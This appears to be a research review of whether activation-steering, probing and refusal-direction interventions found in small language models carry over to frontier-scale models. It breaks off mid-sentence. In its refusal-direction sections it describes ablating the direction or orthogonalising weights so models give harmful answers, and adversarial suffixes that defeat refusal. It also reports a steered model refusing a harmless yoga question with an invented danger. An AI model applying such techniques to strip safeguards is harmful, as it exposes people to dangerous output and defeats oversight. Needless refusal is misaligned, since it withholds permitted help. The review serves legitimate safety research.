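# Whether internal safety interventions found in small language models hold at frontier scale

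## What internal safety interventions are and why they are tested on small models

An internal safety intervention is a procedure that reads or changes a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while turning a prompt into an answer, to monitor or alter behaviour that matters for safety. A developer might check, while a model is running, whether its activations resemble those that harmful requests usually produce, or shift the activations so that the model refuses more often. Most other safety testing looks only at the text a model produces. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that two models can give identical answers through very different internal computations, and that a model may pass a safety test because it has learned to recognise tests.

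Researchers develop most of these procedures on small models, which have about 1 to 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Mid-sized models have about 10 to 100 billion. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, cause the most concern and are probably much larger still. Whether a procedure that works on small models also works on frontier models is an empirical question, and it is harder to state precisely than it seems.

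### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information held at a single token. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer ℓ as

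h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the stream once attention has made its contribution. Unrolled, the formula makes the stream at any layer equal to the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This is why interventions are so easy to build. A vector that an experimenter adds at layer 10 has the same form as the layer's own output, and it stays in the sum unless a later layer writes something that cancels it.

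The stack's width is the length of the vector, and its depth is the number of layers. Both grow with model size in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) lists the models' widths and depths, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives their parameter counts.

| Model | Width | Layers | Parameters, without embeddings and vision encoder |
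|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 26 | 0.7 billion |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 34 | 3.2 billion |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | 48 | 10.8 billion |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 62 | 25.6 billion |

From the smallest model (1B) to the largest (27B), width grows 4.7-fold and depth 2.4-fold. A vector found in the 1B model has 1,152 entries, so researchers cannot simply add it to the 27B model's residual stream, which has 5,376. Instead, they reuse the method for finding the vector. Layer numbers do not carry over either, because layer 13 is halfway up the 1B model but about a fifth of the way up the 27B. Researchers therefore compare relative depth, a layer's position divided by the total number of layers.

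### Directions, steering and ablation

A direction is a vector in activation space along which some concept or behaviour varies. The commonest way to find one is the difference in means. The researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, A and B, records the activation h at a chosen layer and token, and subtracts one average from the other:

r = mean(h | A) − mean(h | B)

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared a chat model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to find a refusal direction, meaning a direction whose presence makes the model refuse. They computed a candidate at every layer for each token that follows the user's instruction, then kept the one that did best on separate validation prompts.

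Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αr

The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. With r̂ for the vector r rescaled to length 1,

h′ = h − (h·r̂)r̂

Arditi and colleagues steer at a single layer but ablate at every layer and token, so that no later layer can write the direction back. They also show that permanently removing the r̂ component from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream has the same effect, because the model can then never produce it.

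An example with a stream of width two shows the arithmetic. Suppose two harmful prompts give the activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two harmless ones give (1, 1) and (3, 3). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so r = (3, 4), which has length 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A new harmless prompt with activation (2, 1) has a component along r̂ of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering with α = 1 moves it to (5, 5), where the component is 7, close to the harmful average of 7.8. Ablating (5, 5) subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). Ablating the original (2, 1) gives the same result, because the two points differ only along r and ablation removes the component in that direction.

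Ablation differs from steering in reverse, though, because it sets the component to zero, which is below the harmless prompts' average of 2.8. The example also shows why steering strength is best stated relative to the length of the activation, not as α alone. The vector r is more than twice as long as the activation (2, 1), so adding it changes that activation greatly, but r is less than a quarter as long as (20, 10).

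### Probes, features and circuits

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations, and developers already use probes to monitor some deployed systems. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training sets the weights w and the offset b, and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. In the two-dimensional example, setting w = r̂ and b = −5.3 would put the boundary midway between the two group averages. The probe would then give the harmless activation (2, 1) a probability of about 0.04 and the steered activation (5, 5) a probability of about 0.85.

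The usual measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.2, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because the AUROC depends only on ranking, it doesn't change when every score rises by the same amount. But such a shift can change which examples trigger a monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed threshold.

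Difference in means and probes both require the researcher to name the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions, called features, and most entries of z are zero. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises

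‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. The dictionary is commonly four to eight times as wide as the stream. At eight times the width, a dictionary for a single layer of Gemma 3 27B would have 43,008 features. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels it. The label can be wrong, and a feature that looks meaningful may not affect what the model does.

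A circuit is a set of connected components, such as attention heads, MLPs or features, that together carry out a particular computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads work together so that a model can pick up a pattern from earlier in its prompt. Circuits give the most detailed descriptions of a model's computation and take the most work to establish. Most current methods explain how a model chooses one token at a time, but behaviour such as deception extends over many tokens.

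### Why small models

Internal safety interventions require access to a model's activations, which commercial text-in, text-out interfaces do not provide. Researchers outside the large companies therefore work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For a long time most of the convenient ones were small, and researchers have built up tools for them, such as the public collections of trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

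Larger models also need more memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 1B model takes 2 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, while a 27B model takes 54. Researchers don't know beforehand which layer carries the best direction, so a careful study tries them all. Gemma 3 27B needs roughly 37 times as much arithmetic per token as the 1B model and has 2.4 times as many layers, so the same search takes nearly ninety times as much computation. A student who finds a bug can rerun the search on the small model ten times in an afternoon.

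Open weights are now available for very large models, so a lack of them no longer explains why interventions are tested on small ones. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French developer released the model in October 2026. Amazon followed in December with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active for any one token, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it sends each token through only a fraction of its network. This reduces computation but saves little memory, because all the parameters must be available, and at two bytes each they fill 2.2 terabytes. Such models are also harder to compare by size, because it is unclear whether Ergo should count as a model of 55 billion parameters or 1.1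 trillion.

Controlled comparisons need models of several sizes from one developer, which narrows the range of sizes available. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the largest dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) in Google's Gemma 4 family has 31 billion parameters, only slightly more than its predecessor.

### How large frontier models are

Outsiders do not know how large the leading closed models are. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to estimate their sizes from how many obscure facts they can recall, reasoning that a fact takes up storage whatever the model's design. He calibrated 1,400 questions on 93 open models of known size and put the uncertainty at about a factor of three in either direction, which was optimistic. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, removed ambiguous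 questions and corrected a scoring inconsistency, and the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. The critique warned against trusting the lower figure too, and Li replied that the method cannot yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

Developers occasionally disclose the size of a frontier model. Elon Musk said xAI's Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters and Grok 4.6, then still in training, has 2 trillion, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026). If those figures are typical, frontier models are about 200 times the size of an 8-billion-parameter model, whereas the largest Gemma 3 model is 27 times the size of the smallest.

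"Frontier scale" is a loose term for the most capable systems, which differ from small models in training as well as parameter count. An open model with a trillion parameters may therefore be a poor stand-in for frontier systems, even if it matches them in size.

### Four questions inside "does it hold?"

A claim that a small-model finding "holds" in a larger model can mean at least four things.

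Finding a difference in means in two models does not show that they share the same structure, since any two averages can be subtracted. The test is whether the resulting vector separates prompts that were not used to compute it, and whether moving activations along it changes behaviour. Accuracy on the training prompts can mislead when the models differ in width because, barring coincidences, a linear probe can fit any labelling, even a random one, of as many points as the residual stream has dimensions. Given 4,000 prompts with random labels, a probe on Gemma 3 27B could sort them perfectly, while one on the 1B model would almost certainly fail. The larger model would then seem to represent the concept more clearly, only because its probe had more dimensions to fit.

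If the structure is at the same relative depth in small and large models, a researcher can use little compute to find the layer in a small model and then go straight to the matching layer in a large one. Otherwise, the matching layer may yield a weak direction, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the large model lacks the structure.

An intervention strength α tuned on one model may do nothing in a model with longer activation vectors, or badly disrupt one with shorter vectors. Even when α is scaled to the length of the activations, the two models' later layers may respond differently to the intervention.

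Testing an intervention means checking whether it changes the behaviour as intended without damaging the model. Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". A model that has stopped apologising may be producing nonsense, so this count alone cannot distinguish a successful intervention from a broken model. For this reason, they added a second score from a classifier that judges whether the answer is harmful. They also ran general ability tests on the altered models.

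The answers to the four questions can differ in any combination. A negative result at one fixed layer and one fixed strength is especially hard to interpret, because a failure on any of them could have caused it.

### Kinds of evidence

Reading a model's activations and altering them support different conclusions. A probe that detects a property shows that the activations contain that information, but the model may never use it. Steering and ablation test whether a direction affects behaviour. But Barez and colleagues stress that knowing where a computation happens does not guarantee control over it, partly because other components can make up for one that an experimenter has disabled.

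A study's design limits what it can show about the effect of model size. Theory can show, under stated assumptions, why a finding should transfer and when it should fail, but it cannot establish that a given model meets those assumptions. Controlled comparisons, which apply one procedure to several sizes of a model family, come closest to isolating the effect of scale, but they never isolate it completely because the models differ in other ways. For example, Gemma 3 1B lacks the vision encoder that the larger Gemma 3 models have, and its MLP layers are six times as wide as its residual stream, compared with four times in the 27B model. Such comparisons also cannot extend beyond the largest model in the family that the developer has released.

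A case study of one large model can prove that a structure exists at that size, but researchers cannot attribute the structure to scale without putting smaller models through the same procedure. Developers' reports are the only direct evidence about the internals of closed frontier systems. Outsiders cannot rerun the experiments and usually cannot even tell how large the model is.

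## Theory: reasons to expect transfer across model sizes, and reasons to doubt it

The fullest case for trusting small-model results is a policy proposal. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) argues that any laboratory releasing a frontier model should also have to release a small open "analog" of it, because safety methods that outsiders develop on the analog will work on the original.

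### The analog-model proposal

Upadhyay and colleagues cite experiments that have already transferred interventions from small models to larger ones, and they give two reasons to expect further transfer. First, models trained on similar data come to represent it in similar ways, increasingly so as they grow. Second, capabilities improve smoothly with size, so small-model findings should not suddenly stop applying at some scale. If this is right, outside researchers can find a fault in a small analog model, develop a fix there and hand it to the laboratory without needing access to its main model.

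The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters as the frontier model, or 7.5 to 75 billion for a model of 1.5 trillion, the size Musk gave for Grok 4.5. It would have a closely matching architecture and the same training data and objectives, and its post-training would use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. The laboratory would publish the weights under a permissive licence within one to three months of the main release, along with a model card, a general description of the data, and the training scripts or equivalent documentation. Releases would be voluntary or incentivised for the first year. After that, regulators would enforce the rule through existing law, such as the US Export Control Reform Act and the EU AI Act, using fines or temporary bans on new releases.

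Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of a frontier training budget. That looks too low. As they acknowledge, training computation on a fixed dataset rises in proportion to parameter count, so a dense analog trained on all the data would need 0.5% to 5% of the frontier model's computation. They reply that the analog can share infrastructure such as data annotation with the main run, but 98% of their estimate is GPU time. Even at fifty times the price, the analog would be a small part of a frontier budget, so the proposal depends much more on whether fixes transfer.

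The experiments that Upadhyay and colleagues cite stop far short of frontier scale. By their account, a study led by one of their co-authors took a vector that disables a planted backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger phrase) in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The team converted the vector for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%. Another team moved seven steering directions from 1B and 3B Llama models into an 8B one, which responded to increasing steering strength much as it did with its own vectors. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite work in which a large model learns from a small model's labels, but this method works through outputs, so it is not evidence that the two models' internal directions correspond. They concede that the research is at an early stage and that behaviours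 unique to frontier models may not appear in a smaller analog.

### Do representations converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as networks improve, their representations approach a shared statistical model of the world, even when the networks differ in architecture or when one handles images and the other text.

To test this across models of different widths, researchers compare relations among inputs instead of individual activation entries. One measure, mutual k-nearest neighbours, finds the k inputs closest to a given input in each model and counts how many appear in both lists. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two models' similarity scores for all pairs of inputs. It equals 1 when the two sets of activations are identical except for rotation and rescaling.

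*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that global measures such as CKA rise with width even when two models have nothing in common. In the paper's idealised case, where activations are independent and vary equally in every direction, two models of width d run on n inputs have a CKA of about d/(n + d) by chance. With 10,000 inputs, this is 0.10 at the width of Gemma 3 1B and 0.35 at the width of Gemma 3 27B. A plot of CKA against model size would therefore slope upwards even without convergence. The chance level of the neighbour measure, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width.

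Depth adds a smaller bias. Researchers often report the best match over all pairs of layers. Two 26-layer models have 676 pairs and two 62-layer models have 3,844, so the best match between deeper models is more likely to be due to chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing of inputs, recomputing the scores many times, and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent global convergence disappeared. Inputs still had similar neighbours across models, but the distances between those neighbours did not match. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that the original trend appears only in the neighbour measure.

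Neighbour agreement is weak support for moving a steering vector between models, because two models can agree on which prompts are close together and still arrange distant groups differently. A difference in means joins the centres of two large groups of prompts, which may lie far apart. However, Gröger and colleagues tested the hypothesis by comparing vision models with language models, and two language models that one developer trained on the same text are more likely to agree. The wider dispute also continues, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) claims that even language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, when compared by the vectors that push each model towards a given word.

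### Smooth loss curves

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls with size. A common form is

L(N) = E + A/N^a

where N is the number of parameters and E, A and a are constants fitted to data. Upadhyay and colleagues infer from such smooth curves that an intervention tested in an analog will have predictable effects in a larger model. This does not follow, because the loss is an average over every token and a mechanism can change completely without moving it. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on the machinery for refusing requests, and a larger model handles those tokens by a new mechanism that cuts their loss from 3 to 1. The average falls by 0.0002, which nobody would notice on a curve running from 2.5 to 2.4. Refusal also owes much to post-training, which pretraining loss curves do not cover.

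Two models can have similar losses even though their internal representations fit together imperfectly. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) ran the lower layers of a small model, converted the result with a linear map, and fed it into the upper layers of a larger model from the same family. On web text, Gemma 2 2B has a loss of 2.52 and Gemma 2 9B a loss of 2.36, while the stitched model has a loss of 3.28, worse than either. The stitched model still predicts text reasonably well, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence for a weak form of shared representation. Their GPT-2 pair fits together better, with a loss of 3.07 for the small model, 2.77 for the medium model, and 3.08 for the stitched model.

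### Width, depth and activation size

Upadhyay and colleagues also appeal to superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles. They expect larger models to give each feature more room while the feature directions stay stable.

Geometry gives only partial support to the idea that probes and steering work more cleanly in larger models. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and is typically about 1/√d in size, which is 0.029 at Gemma 3 1B's width of 1,152 and 0.014 at the 27B model's 5,376. These overlaps add up, so if k other features are active at strength 1, projecting the activation onto one feature's direction picks up noise of about √(k/d). With 100 active features, the noise is 0.29 in the 1B model and 0.14 in the 27B model, against a signal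 of 1. Probes should then be less noisy in the larger model, and steering should disturb unrelated features less. But a larger model probably has more features active at once. If the number grows in proportion to width, to 467, the 27B model's noise is also 0.29. Learned features also aren't random directions, so 1/√d is only a reference point for how much they overlap.

Depth is another reason to doubt transfer. An edit at one layer changes the input to every later layer, and those layers may partly cancel the edit's effect, which researchers call self-repair. If some components contribute to a behaviour only when others are inactive, silencing the others activates these backups, so self-repair does not require a special mechanism.

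Suppose that each later layer cancels 2% (an invented figure) of what remains of an edit made halfway up the network. In Gemma 3 1B, 77% of the edit would survive the remaining 13 layers, while in Gemma 3 27B, 53% would survive the remaining 31. Greater depth therefore gives a model more opportunity to compensate for an edit. This does not show that larger models compensate more, because real layers can also amplify an edit, and each layer of a deeper network may do proportionately less. Even ablating a direction at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues do, does not prevent later layers from producing the same behaviour through another direction.

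The effect of adding a vector also depends on the length of the activation it is added to. A vector of length 10 is 20% as long as an activation of length 50, but only 5% as long as one of length 200. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation, it turns the shorter activation by about 11 degrees and the longer one by about 3. This angle largely determines the effect, because transformers rescale activations before each layer uses them. Turning the longer activation by the same angle as the shorter one would take a vector of length 40.

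Differences between real models can be far greater. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured how much activations vary among texts of the same kind. The variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B, so the standard deviations differ by a factor of more than 600. The models come from different families, so this gap is weak evidence about the effect of size.

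### Carrying directions from small models to large ones

Several teams have tested directly whether two models share enough geometry to be useful. They run both models on the same text, collect pairs of activations, and use regression to find the matrix W and offset b that best satisfy

h_large ≈ W h_small + b

A steering direction r in the small model becomes Wr in the large one. The offset b cancels because r is the difference between two averages and b shifts both equally.

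Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that such a map exists between any two models that share a tokenizer and training data. They explain this by suggesting that each model's activations are a compressed view of one larger set of shared features. They fitted a map from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, using ten million tokens for the base models, and used it to convert steering vectors for a range of multiple-choice behaviours. On most of these tasks, the converted vectors shifted the 9B model's answers in a way that correlated closely with the effects of its own vectors.

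A converted vector also suppressed refusal about as well as a native one, but this test used only 15 samples at each strength. Bello and colleagues had first searched both models for layers where steering worked, so the test does not show that results from a small model can replace the search in a large one. Their formula for the converted vector keeps the offset b, which adds a constant vector unrelated to refusal. They leave open whether vectors from a 100-million-parameter model could steer a model with 70 billion parameters.

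The text used to fit the map also matters. Bello and colleagues point out that the backdoor study behind the analog-model proposal mainly used a nonlinear map, fitted it on the same data that defined the steering vectors, and had mixed or negative results with affine maps (a matrix plus an offset). A map fitted on prompts involving the concept can encode how the large model represents it, and transfer is supposed to work without that information. *PRISM* (2026), a study of tool-calling models, guards against this by fitting its map only on benign inputs.

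Even within one model family, an average success rate can hide complete failures. Chen and colleagues took vectors that change the language a model replies in and transferred them between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For some languages the transferred vector worked about as well as a native one and for others hardly at all, with few cases in between. Transfer tended to work better for common languages. In the GPT-2 models, they found that SAE features for sentence structure mostly transferred, while features for meaning tended either to transfer well or to fail. Refusal and deception are closer to meaning than to structure, so successful transfer of a dozen other concepts would be weak evidence that these two transfer.

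One possible reason for the failures is that a linear map from a small model cannot reach every dimension of a larger one. The residual stream has 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in the 9B model, so a linear map from the first to the second can reach at most 64% of the larger model's dimensions. From Gemma 3 1B to 27B, the limit is 21%. If the large model represents a concept in the remaining dimensions, no direction mapped from the small model can reach it. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use much of their extra room for increasingly specific concepts.

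Probes appear to transfer between models better than steering vectors do. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, then used the maps to move probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment from one model to another. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, so if the target model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.90, a transferred one would score between about 0.82 and 0.86. Difference-in-means vectors kept a smaller share of their steering effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds set beforehand. These models are similar in size, so the experiment tests transfer between families rather than across sizes.

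Whether an intervention transfers can depend on how layers are matched between models. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) reports that a refusal-steering direction transferred from a 1B Llama model to 3B and 8B ones when the method learned which layers correspond. Matching layers by relative depth almost completely failed on the same models. Transfer between model families was weaker.

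Matching layers by relative depth worked well enough in the largest test so far. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, built a direction in Qwen3 1.7B that makes a reasoning model less likely to recheck its work, then mapped it into three larger Qwen3 models, at about 70% of the depth in each. The table gives the intervention's strength as a multiple of the activation's length. The savings were measured on 400 mathematics questions, and the accuracy changes on a harder set of 128 competition problems.

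| Qwen3 model | Strength | Tokens saved | Accuracy change on competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 1.00 | 30.2% | −7.0 points |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −3.2 points |
| 30B-A3B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −5.4 points |
| 235B-A22B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −5.6 points |

Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers longer, so the maps alone do not explain the savings. The savings are equal partly because Vitenko chose each model's strength to come close to the source model's saving on separate development questions. These strengths do not change steadily with model size, and nobody could have predicted the value of 1.50 from the smaller models. At a strength of 2, the 235B model reached its token limit in 39% of attempts, which Vitenko attributes to loops.

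Transfer also made the methods less effective. On the 8B model, a difference-in-means direction computed in the model itself saved 26.7% of tokens, while the corresponding direction mapped from the 1.7B model saved 22.0%. An interpreter trained on the small model recovered 33% to 39% of the variation in the larger models' activations, compared with 63% in the small model's own.

Vitenko's largest target has 235 billion parameters, about a sixth as many as a 1.5-trillion-parameter model, and uses only 22 billion of them for any one token. The behaviour tested was rechecking mathematics, and there is no obvious reason to expect a model to resist interference with it. The largest target for refusal in these mapping experiments has 9 billion parameters.

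### What counts as the same mechanism

A claim that a mechanism transfers is incomplete until it specifies what should stay the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which components of two models can correspond:

- function: they do the same job;
- position: they occupy the same layer or the same relative depth;
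- development: they appear at the same point in training;
- relation: they interact with other components in the same way;
- configuration: they occupy a similar region of weight or activation space.

Trott treats shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. Other kinds of correspondence make that claim stronger and more useful. If models of every size had a refusal direction, but at a different relative depth in each, the directions would correspond in function but not in position. The mapping experiments mostly test configuration.

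Trott tested development and position on 1-back heads, which are very simple attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. The models came from Pythia, an open family trained on about 300 billion tokens. Each of the smaller Pythia sizes has nine versions that differ in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters. Trott took the models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters at 16 points in training, ran them on ten English stories, and recorded the average attention each head gave to the preceding token.

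In all four sizes, the heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. On average, training curves had a correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between two different sizes. In larger models the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and reached a higher peak. The curves of different-sized models also matched more closely when both models were larger, which fits the convergence hypothesis.

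The heads' positions were much less consistent. Among the 14-million-parameter models, the heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others, and positions agreed little between sizes, apart from some tendency towards the middle layers. Most model families offer only one seed per size, so a researcher who finds a structure at different depths in a 1B and a 27B model cannot tell whether the difference is due to size or chance.

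The study measured where the heads direct their attention, but not what they contribute to the model's predictions. A 1.5-trillion-parameter model is also more than 3,000 times the size of the largest model it tested. Trott chose 1-back heads because they are simple and clearly useful for predicting text. If even these heads do not keep their position, researchers should not assume that a refusal mechanism will.

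### What the two cases predict

The most informative experiment would map a direction from a small model into a series of larger ones, compute the same direction directly in each larger model, and compare the effects of the two. If representations converge, the ratio of the mapped direction's effect to the directly computed one's should stay steady or rise with model size. If larger models put new distinctions into dimensions that the small model lacks, the ratio should fall, most steeply for specific, rarely needed concepts.

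Under superposition, if the number of active features stays constant, interference in probes and the side effects of a push of the same relative size should both roughly halve from Gemma 3 1B to 27B. If that number grows in proportion to width, neither should fall.

If later layers partly undo an edit to a model's activations (self-repair), less of the edit would remain by the last layer of a deeper model, even if it started at the same relative size as in a shallower one. Researchers would then need a stronger edit, or edits at several layers, to change the deeper model's behaviour. A study that records activations only at the edited layer would miss this, because self-repair happens in the layers after it.

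Many possible results would not decide between the two cases. If a larger model needs a different layer or strength, it may still share the small model's structure, and the remedy is to retune the intervention. It would be much worse for the analog-model proposal if a thorough search across layers and intervention strengths in a large model found no direction controlling a behaviour that a single direction controls in smaller models of the same family, because researchers would then have no fix to carry over.

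## Controlled comparisons: refusal directions in models of different sizes

In a 2024 study, Arditi and colleagues searched 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters for a direction that controls refusal, and found one in every model. The claim that a single direction governs refusal comes from this study. Later researchers have mostly accepted that such a direction can control refusal, but have disputed whether it is the only one.

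### Thirteen models in five families

The models were Qwen (1.8B, 7B, 14B and 72B), Yi (6B and 34B), Gemma (2B and 7B), Llama 2 (7B, 13B and 70B) and Llama 3 (8B and 70B). Qwen and Yi had learned to refuse by imitating example answers, while Gemma and Llama had learned through preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the answers that raters prefer. The result therefore doesn't depend on one developer or one kind of safety training.

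A candidate direction had to pass three tests on 64 validation prompts. Adding it had to make the model more likely than not to refuse harmless instructions, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged. It also had to come from the first four-fifths of the network, because a direction close to the output might encode only the first word of a refusal. Arditi and colleagues chose the passing candidate whose removal reduced refusal most. They call the result an existence proof, because searching for the best candidate shows that a working direction exists but gives little evidence of how many others do.

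On new prompts, the unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. With the direction ablated, they refused far fewer and often gave harmful answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions more often. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. This invented reason suggests that the direction represents something like a judgement that the request is harmful, and not only a tendency to apologise.

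Ablation did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the topics that models refuse.

The validation results show what varied with model size. They give the log-odds that a model's first word is one that typically opens a refusal. A value of 0 means an even chance, and −4.2 means about 1.4%. Each family has its own list of opening words, so the figures are comparable only within a family.

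| Model | Relative depth of the direction | Harmful prompts, direction ablated | Harmless prompts, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 63% | −4.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 53% | −5.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 58% | −5.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 72B | 78% | −4.2 | 1.9 |
| Yi 6B | 63% | −6.7 | 2.0 |
| Yi 34B | 62% | −11.1 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 56% | −14.4 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 50% | −12.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 44% | −5.3 | 5.9 |
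| Llama 2 13B | 65% | −4.4 | 2.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 26% | −4.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | −9.7 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 31% | −7.8 | 0.1 |

Ablation worked at every size. Its effect was slightly weaker in the largest model than in the smallest in four of the five families, but even where it was weakest, few responses opened with a refusal. The depth of the chosen layer shows no consistent trend with model size. It shifts towards the output in the largest Qwen model and towards the input in the largest Llama 2 model, and the 13B Llama 2 model is out of line with both the 7B and 70B models. Some of this variation may arise because the search selects only the best layer, even if several others do almost as well.

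The oddest result is from Llama 3 70B. Adding the direction made refusal only slightly more likely than not, although the same procedure made it almost certain in Llama 3 8B. The search ranked candidate directions by the effect of removing them, so another direction in the 70B model might induce refusal better. Still, someone who wanted to make a large model refuse more, which is the defensive use of the finding, could not have assumed from the 8B result that the chosen direction would work.

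In a second test, most of Llama 2 70B's apparent resistance to the alteration came from its system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation). Arditi and colleagues gave altered Llama 2 and Qwen models 159 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, together with each model's default system prompt. The altered Llama 2 models gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests at 7B, 6.9% at 13B and 4.4% at 70B. Without the system prompt, the figures were 79.9%, 61.0% and 62.9%, so some difference between the 7B and 70B models remained. Llama 2's system prompt explicitly tells the model to avoid harmful content, and Arditi and colleagues suspect that the altered models were simply following it. Qwen's much shorter prompt has no such guidance, and the altered Qwen models gave harmful answers to 78% to 84% of requests at all three sizes tested.

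The refusal direction has been found at every model size tested, but the evidence about how models produce it comes from only one. Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of the 13 models. On a harmful request, these heads attend mainly to the instruction. When the researchers appended an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to defeat refusal, the heads attended to the suffix instead, and the activation's alignment with the refusal direction fell to about the level of a harmless request. This analysis covers only one suffix.

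The largest model has 72 billion parameters, about a twentieth of the size Musk gave for Grok 4.5. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to larger or proprietary models.

### Sufficient, but not unique

Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their experiments show that adding it is enough to cause refusal and that removing it is enough to prevent most refusals. Neither result rules out other directions with the same effects.

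For example, suppose a model refuses whenever the two coordinates of its activation add up to more than 3, and a harmful request produces (2, 2). Ablating the first coordinate leaves (0, 2), which adds up to 2, so the model complies. Ablating the second leaves (2, 0), with the same result. So two directions at right angles each control refusal, although the model applies only one test.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, went looking for such alternatives. Instead of subtracting averages, they started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, a method of repeated small corrections, until it had the properties of a refusal direction. They then extended the search to whole regions of activation space, which they call concept cones. A cone of dimension N contains every combination

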